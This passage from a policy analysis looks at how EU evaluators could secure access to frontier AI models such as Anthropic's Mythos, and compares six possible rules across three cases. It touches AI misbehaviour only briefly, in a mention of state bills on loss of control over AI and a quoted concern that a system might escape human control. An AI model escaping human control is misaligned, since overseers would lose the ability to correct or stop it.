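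Being American, or close to the American government, better explains who got access. The launch partners, the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back and the only ones to get Mythos 5.1 at release were all American. After the export control, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their research. Its announcement mentioned nothing similar for the EU or the UK. Britain's closeness to Washington may have helped in April, when Anthropic briefed both governments, but it did not get Britain access to Mythos 5.1 at release.

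A developer's home country does not always get better access than other jurisdictions. The NSA lost Mythos 5 in June along with everyone else, and OpenAI, also an American company, offered a restricted model to the Commission in May. OpenAI also faced pressure from Washington, and in June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The two companies probably acted differently in May partly for commercial reasons, since OpenAI gained goodwill in Brussels at Anthropic's expense.

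OpenAI's speed in September is weaker evidence, because GPT-6 Astra was on general sale and ENISA could have bought an account on the first day. Mythos 5 was not for sale to the public anywhere, so GPT-5.5-Cyber is the fairer comparison.

CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU should not have to petition a private American company to see a threat to its own infrastructure. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. The office should have that capacity, but the British had it and still reportedly went without Mythos 5.1. Skilled staff make a company more willing to share a model and can use it well once they have it, but they can't make the company or its government hand it over.

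Legal compulsion could secure access, at least from the company, but it played little visible part here. The UK was testing Mythos Preview in April without any law on frontier models, so a law was not necessary. The EU had a law, but its powers did not start until August, two months after Anthropic made its offer. Regnier's warning in May may have encouraged the offer, and the powers may have hurried the final agreement, since ENISA got access within six weeks of their start. The end of the security talks or approval from Washington would explain the timing equally well. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference.

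ENISA's tests look more like a voluntary arrangement than an early example of the AI Act at work, which is how The Next Web presents them. The Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access to a model, and Regnier described access that Anthropic had granted after talks.

The Commission probably had a stronger legal claim than it needed to use. In April, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO the obvious objection, that Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market. But Fable 5, which has been on sale in the EU since June, shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, so the Commission's guidelines would probably treat the two as one. From 2 August, the AI Office could therefore have argued that its powers over Fable 5 extended to Mythos 5.

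## Rules that protect evaluators' access

Anthropic and the US government decided when European evaluators could test Claude Mythos, and the AI Office's own powers took effect almost four months into the wait. Lawmakers can make their evaluators less dependent on a foreign company's caution and another government's security policy, though they can't control either. Six kinds of rule might help, and they can be tested against three cases: Italy's order against ChatGPT, Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal Llama models, and the wait for Mythos.

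### Inspecting any company that does business in the EU

The AI Act gives the AI Office authority over a general-purpose model once a company places the model on the EU market. A broader rule would require any developer with, say, €500 million a year in EU sales to let the AI Office examine all its frontier models, including those it sells only in other countries.

EU merger control already works much like this. It covers companies with enough turnover in the EU, wherever they are based, and in 2001 the Commission used it to block a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell.

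Lawmakers did not widen the AI Act in this way when they amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 2 still applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union".

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. Its officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers apply only to systems within the Act's scope, so an inspector at Meta's Dublin office would still need a legal reason to ask about a model that Meta withholds from Europe.

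A rule that applied to any company doing business in the jurisdiction would change incentives most for developers of open-weight models. Meta loses little by excluding Europeans from Llama, but it earns a great deal from advertising to them. If that advertising business made its models subject to inspection, Meta could not avoid inspection by changing Llama's licence.

Companies would have to do some paperwork for models that Europeans can't buy, and the AI Office would have more models to examine with the same staff. The rule would also set an awkward precedent, because every other country where a developer has customers could claim the same right. A company might then have to show dozens of governments, some with poor security, a model it considered too dangerous to sell. The EU could limit the danger by testing on the company's own servers, but it could hardly object if other countries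 copied its law.

### Exempting evaluators from a suspension

A regulator that suspends a service could order the company to keep it running for approved testers. Italy's order against OpenAI had no such exception. If it had, OpenAI would have blocked everyone in the country except the accounts on a list kept by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. South Korea got a similar result in 2025 by stopping new downloads of DeepSeek's app while existing users kept it.

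The GDPR allows an exception for testers, because it lets an authority limit a company's use of data without banning it completely. Testers could agree to the use of their own data but not the data of people the model writes about, so the Garante would have had to specifically allow the use of those people's data.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU have accepted the principle elsewhere. When they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, they wrote in the law's preamble that the ban should not prevent legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that check whether a system complies. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must give data to researchers once a national regulator has checked that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A regulator could use the same checks to draw up a list of testers.

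An exemption that kept a few hundred accounts open for approved testers during a suspension would cost a company almost nothing. It would rarely matter, however, because regulators seldom suspend major models and companies withhold them much more often. It also would not help against a company that refuses to deal with the regulator, as DeepSeek did in Italy. Approved testers can't replace ordinary users either, because regulators learn from ordinary users' complaints which problems are common.

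### Reducing legal uncertainty

GovAI's comparison of the EU and the UK suggests that companies withhold fewer models when regulators explain the law sooner. Regulators can do this by advising a company before a launch, publishing guidance that applies to everyone, or supervising a trial.

The GDPR already requires a form of prior consultation. If a company's own analysis finds a high risk to people that it can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to reply in writing and can take six more in complex cases, for a total of 98 days, not counting time spent waiting for information. Meta waited 341 days between pausing its training on Europeans' posts and hearing that Ireland's regulator was satisfied with its changes. A firm deadline might have cut that by two thirds, if the Irish regulator could have settled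 the matter without asking the other national authorities.

A deadline for the regulator's answer would shorten each delay but could make delays more common. In the earlier invented example, a company earns €20 million a month from a model and would lose €2 billion if a regulator or court found a breach. If it expects to wait 11 months for an answer, waiting costs €220 million, so it launches at once unless it thinks the risk of that loss is above 11%. If the regulator must answer in 14 weeks, waiting costs about €64 million, so the company waits at any risk above about 3%. At a risk of 5%, the deadline would turn an immediate launch into a three-month delay. Residents may benefit because the company would fix problems before they used the product, but evaluators who rely on ordinary accounts would start later.

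**Guidance on training data.** The Commission tried to use its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, to settle whether companies may train AI on personal data without consent. Lawmakers have handled the package in two parts, one on AI and one on data.

The data part would amend the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to let companies train and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, under certain conditions, and to narrow the definition of personal data. Data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the people described.

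In April 2026 the member states' draft compromise explicitly opposed the AI clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed a position that includes it, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presented as a simplification. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, departed from the Commission's proposal by keeping the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

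Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many AI developers already rely on legitimate interests, so the clause would mostly make a disputed practice legally secure. Companies would presumably still have to weigh their interests against people's rights.

The clause is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The political camps in Parliament were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). A company planning a training run can't yet count on the clause, which the member states opposed in April, so for now the attempt to clarify the law has added uncertainty about what the law will be next year.

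The EU's AI Omnibus is already in force, and its main effect is to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Under the Omnibus, providers of generative AI systems already on the market also have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output as artificial.

These changes do little for frontier models because lawmakers did not change the duties on models with systemic risk. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main duties as documented adversarial testing, reducing risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents. A company that withheld a model because of those duties has no new reason to release it.

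A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time before launch and according to an agreed plan. The AI Act originally required each member state to have one running by August 2026, but the AI part of the omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox.

The EU-level sandbox covers AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so two of the delayed products, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, could have qualified. It does not cover a model on its own, so Meta could not have used it to release Llama's weights. Small and medium-sized companies get priority, so OpenAI and Meta might have to wait for a place.

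When a system in a sandbox uses personal data, the data protection authorities must take part in supervising it. This matters because data protection caused most of the delays that GovAI found. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the regulators' guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines for breaking the AI Act, or for breaking other laws whose regulators actively took part. A sandbox could therefore remove most of the expected loss that leads a company to wait, at least during the trial.

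Regulators would need staff for this work, and their guidance to companies would not bind the courts. A court can undo a regulator's work years later, as happened with Italy's fine against OpenAI. A company with a favorable letter from the AI Office would still face some risk from lawsuits, though much less than a company with no guidance.

### Testing before release

A government can agree with companies to test their models before release at a safety institute with secure facilities. The institute might connect to a company's servers or hold a copy of the weights on computers cut off from the internet. With its own copy, it could test without the company watching and continue testing if their relationship worsened. But a second copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from.

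The United States has the widest set of such agreements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. After the Mythos announcement, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the executive order it issued in June set up only a voluntary framework.

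American states have also hesitated to require outside testing. CSIS found that New York and California both wrote a third-party evaluation requirement into their frontier AI bills and then removed it. Of the state laws it compared, only Illinois's includes such a requirement. The EU AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation of general-purpose models.

EU law provides for one kind of test before release. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Office will be responsible for testing the high-risk systems under its supervision that need an independent assessment. The Commission must give the work to accredited testing bodies, which the developer pays. Lawmakers could use the same arrangement for frontier models, so that the AI Office would not have to do every test with its own small staff and developers could not choose a lenient tester.

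An EU institute comparable to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would need something like its 100 technical staff and £100 million. The AI part of the omnibus says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" but gives no figure.

Voluntary agreements last only as long as the company and its government want them to, as AISI reportedly found with Mythos 5.1. A law could require testing before a model goes on sale in the EU, but a company could avoid the test by not selling the model there. The requirement would therefore have to cover any developer with enough European business, including for models it doesn't sell in the EU.

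### Recognising other countries' evaluations

The EU could accept test results from approved institutes abroad instead of repeating the tests. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's inspections of pharmaceutical factories, so they do not both have to inspect the same plants.

A Commission proposal could lead in this direction. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU wanted to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes this as a continuation of existing work with partners and does not mention recognising their results.

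Recognizing another institute's test results takes little work and limits the number of places that hold a dangerous model. But an institute tests for the risks that worry its own government. CSIS found that the American state bills concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An American result on bioweapons could be useful in Brussels, but the EU might have to test for manipulation itself.

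A regulator that relies on other people's tests also learns little about testing. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, compounds. A jurisdiction that gets every result from others for five years may lack the staff to notice when one is wrong. The EU could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of the tests, perhaps one in ten, and sending its own staff to work at the partner institutes.

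### Requiring a company to explain why it withheld a model

A company that releases a frontier model elsewhere but withholds it from the EU could be required to tell the AI Office within 30 days. It would name any law that concerned it, say what change would let it release the model in the EU, and state whether evaluators could have access in the meantime.

No jurisdiction seems to have a rule in force that protects evaluators' access. The closest rule in American law is in California's Senate Bill 53, which, according to CSIS, requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor but does not require them to hire one.

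The duty would be a very small burden for such large companies. GovAI's count implies that four companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases in the EU over eight years, so together they would write roughly five short statements a year. These would show the Commission where its rules cause problems and help researchers, who currently have to guess a company's reasons from its public remarks.

However, companies could use the statements to lobby. A company whose product was unfinished could blame the GDPR in an official statement. Companies' lawyers might also refuse to name a specific law, because doing so could look like an admission that the product breaks it. The Commission could fine companies for false statements and promise not to use a statement as evidence of a breach. Even then, the value of the statements would depend on how frank companies were willing to be.

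### How the rules would have worked in three cases

The table assumes that each rule had been in place before the case began.

| Rule | Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Llama's exclusion of Europeans, from 2024 | The wait for Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of any company doing business in the EU | No. The Garante could already demand information, and OpenAI supplied it. | Partly. The AI Office could have examined the models once its powers began, but other European researchers would have stayed excluded. | Perhaps, if the powers had begun before August. The US order would still have blocked Mythos 5 for 18 days. |
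| Suspension orders that exempt evaluators | Slightly. Testers would have kept ChatGPT for the four weeks. | No. No regulator had ordered Meta to withhold the models. | No. No European regulator had suspended Mythos. |
| Less legal uncertainty | Perhaps. OpenAI could have fixed its notices and age checks before launch, if it had asked for advice. | Probably. A quick decision on training data would have removed Meta's main stated worry, unless Meta was bargaining. | No. Anthropic did not withhold the model over EU law. |
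| Testing before release at a secure institute | No. The Garante's objections concerned data and children, which such an institute would not normally test. | Partly. Meta could have licensed the weights to an official institute while excluding everyone else. | Probably sooner. Secure facilities would have removed one obstacle, but Anthropic and Washington would still have decided. |
| Recognition of foreign evaluations | No. No foreign regulator had yet published a review of ChatGPT's data use. | Partly. The EU could have used tests by teams outside Europe. | The wait would have been as long but mattered less, since the UK published results within a week. |
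| A duty to explain | No. OpenAI had not withheld ChatGPT. | It would not have brought a release, but Meta might have had to name a law instead of blaming "unpredictable" rules. | No. Anthropic had already published its reasons. |

None of the six rules would have helped much in all three cases, because the cases had different causes. Clearer law would probably have helped most with Llama, and a secure institute with Mythos. The ChatGPT ban is the hardest case to improve on, because it lasted four weeks and made OpenAI change the product. A testers' exemption would have made very little difference there.

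The estimate for Mythos is the least certain. ENISA waited 101 days between the public news of Anthropic's offer and confirmation that it had access. Arranging security accounted for some of that time, but neither side has said how much.

Some of the rules work better together. A duty to explain needs a penalty, and a company with no European business can ignore both. The duty should therefore apply to the same companies as the broader inspection right. Using foreign test results would also give the AI Office more time for models nobody else has tested.

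### Companies that would rather leave

A company with €8 billion a year in EU sales would be very unlikely to leave the EU to avoid hosting a few evaluators, though any additional requirement might lead some companies to leave. In 2023, Sam Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the EU but dropped the threat two days later.

A large company with a small European business is more likely to leave, because the AI Act's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A company with €40 billion in worldwide turnover and €500 million in EU sales could face a fine of €1.2 billion, more than two years of those sales. It might prefer to leave, especially if it thought it could not comply. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the fine for refusing to show an unsold model to a share of EU sales. At 20%, that company would risk €100 million, which would still hurt but would no longer exceed its EU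 sales.

A company with no European revenue has nothing to lose by leaving. None of the six rules would have made DeepSeek answer questions, although European testers can download its models.

### Leaks from evaluators

Companies worry that testers will leak a model or information about its design, and more testers mean more chances of a leak. Suppose that each institute holding a model has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year. If each of the 27 EU member states tested the model separately, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24% (1 − 0.99<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.24), compared with 1% for a single EU institute.

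The 1% figure is invented and the true one may be much lower, but the comparison supports having one well-protected EU facility that shares its results instead of many national ones. It is also the best argument for recognising foreign evaluations. A company would have less reason to object to the EU's inspection right if the EU used it only for questions that a partner's tests had not already answered.

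### Orders from the home government

EU rules can't overcome an American export control. When the US order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models, the Commission could respond only through diplomacy. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that the Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called Europe a trusted partner and wanted the EU to depend less on foreign technology.

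The EU could ask Washington for the same kind of exemption that a European regulator could write into a suspension order. An export control that barred foreign nationals would then exempt named institutes in allied countries. American officials would have some reason to agree, because AISI's tests have found weaknesses in American models that other testers missed. But the EU has no means of making them agree.

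The alternative is to develop frontier models in Europe, so that no foreign government can switch them off. But in September von der Leyen said that Europe could benefit from the technology without developing it itself. If the EU follows that policy, it will depend on American goodwill for access to the best models, whatever its own law requires.

### Weakening protections to keep models

A regulator that fears losing models may also give up protections that residents want. Critics think this is already happening in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. In *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, the privacy group noyb said the Council's position creates massive loopholes for AI. Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory,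 which tracks lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate.

The evidence doesn't show that fear of exclusion changed the member states' minds between April and October. GovAI published its findings on delayed models in June, and the timing fits that explanation, but the Council's stated aim was simplification. The governments also kept the existing definition of personal data, which would have been less likely if they were willing to accept whatever companies wanted.

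People would lose little from the AI clause if courts would have allowed companies to train on the basis of legitimate interests anyway. But if Europe's highest court would have required consent, the clause would remove that protection before any court had established it.

The case for weakening the GDPR to attract models was stronger in 2024 than it is now. GovAI found no publicly released model late or missing in the EU in the first five months of 2026, even though the GDPR's text had not changed since the years of delay. Agents that read people's email, such as Dots and Muse, still reached EU consumers late, in December 2026, but OpenAI and Meta launched them without waiting for the omnibus.

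Evaluators also don't need weaker privacy law. The AI Office could examine Llama under a broader inspection right without Meta gaining any right to train on Europeans' posts. Officials who confuse the two kinds of access may give up residents' protections for something their evaluators could get another way.

Some of the six rules carry this risk more than others. A deadline makes a regulator answer sooner but leaves it free to say no. An overworked authority may still approve requests just to meet the date. A sandbox is riskier, because it suspends fines and brings officials into long contact with the company they supervise. Publishing the sandbox's plan and results would help outsiders notice if officials became too lenient.

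### The Commission's September 2026 demand

On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that to operate in the EU, companies must prove their AI services are safe for citizens (Reuters, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, The Jerusalem Post). According to Odoğlu (2026), *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine güvenlik yükümlülüğü hatırlatması*, Regnier wanted the newest models in Europe but would not compromise on safety standards. He said that complying with EU rules was a legal duty, not a choice, and that ENISA had access to most of the most advanced models.

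Regnier was restating the AI Act at a press briefing, and he put it more strongly than the Act does. A company can sell a general-purpose model without the AI Office's prior approval, and the Office checks afterwards whether the company met its duties. The Act requires an assessment before sale only for high-risk systems, and lawmakers have just postponed those rules.

If the Commission did make proof of safety a condition of sale, whether companies withheld more models would depend on how clear the requirements were. A company could plan around a published list of tests and a deadline for the AI Office's answer, but it would have good reason to wait if nobody had said what counts as proof. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also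 thought it had no credible plan for a system that might escape human control.

The AI Office would struggle to check the proof. The four companies in GovAI's study released about 47 models a year on average. If the Office's 36 staff worked in teams of six, spent 20 business days on each model and did nothing else, they could evaluate about 66 a year. That would leave little time for the dozens of other developers. Accredited testers paid by the companies could do most of the work, as lawmakers have already arranged for some high-risk systems.

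Regnier said the burden of proof falls on companies that offer services to Europeans. A company that withholds its most dangerous model therefore doesn't have to prove anything about it, even if people elsewhere could use it to harm Europeans. The broader inspection right would close this gap by letting the AI Office ask about the withheld model as a condition of the company selling its other models.

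Two days later, von der Leyen took a softer approach, offering to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down. Members of the European Parliament gave her plans a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The companies do not seem to have treated Regnier's demand as a new barrier, since Dots and Muse both reached EU consumers less than three months after he made it.
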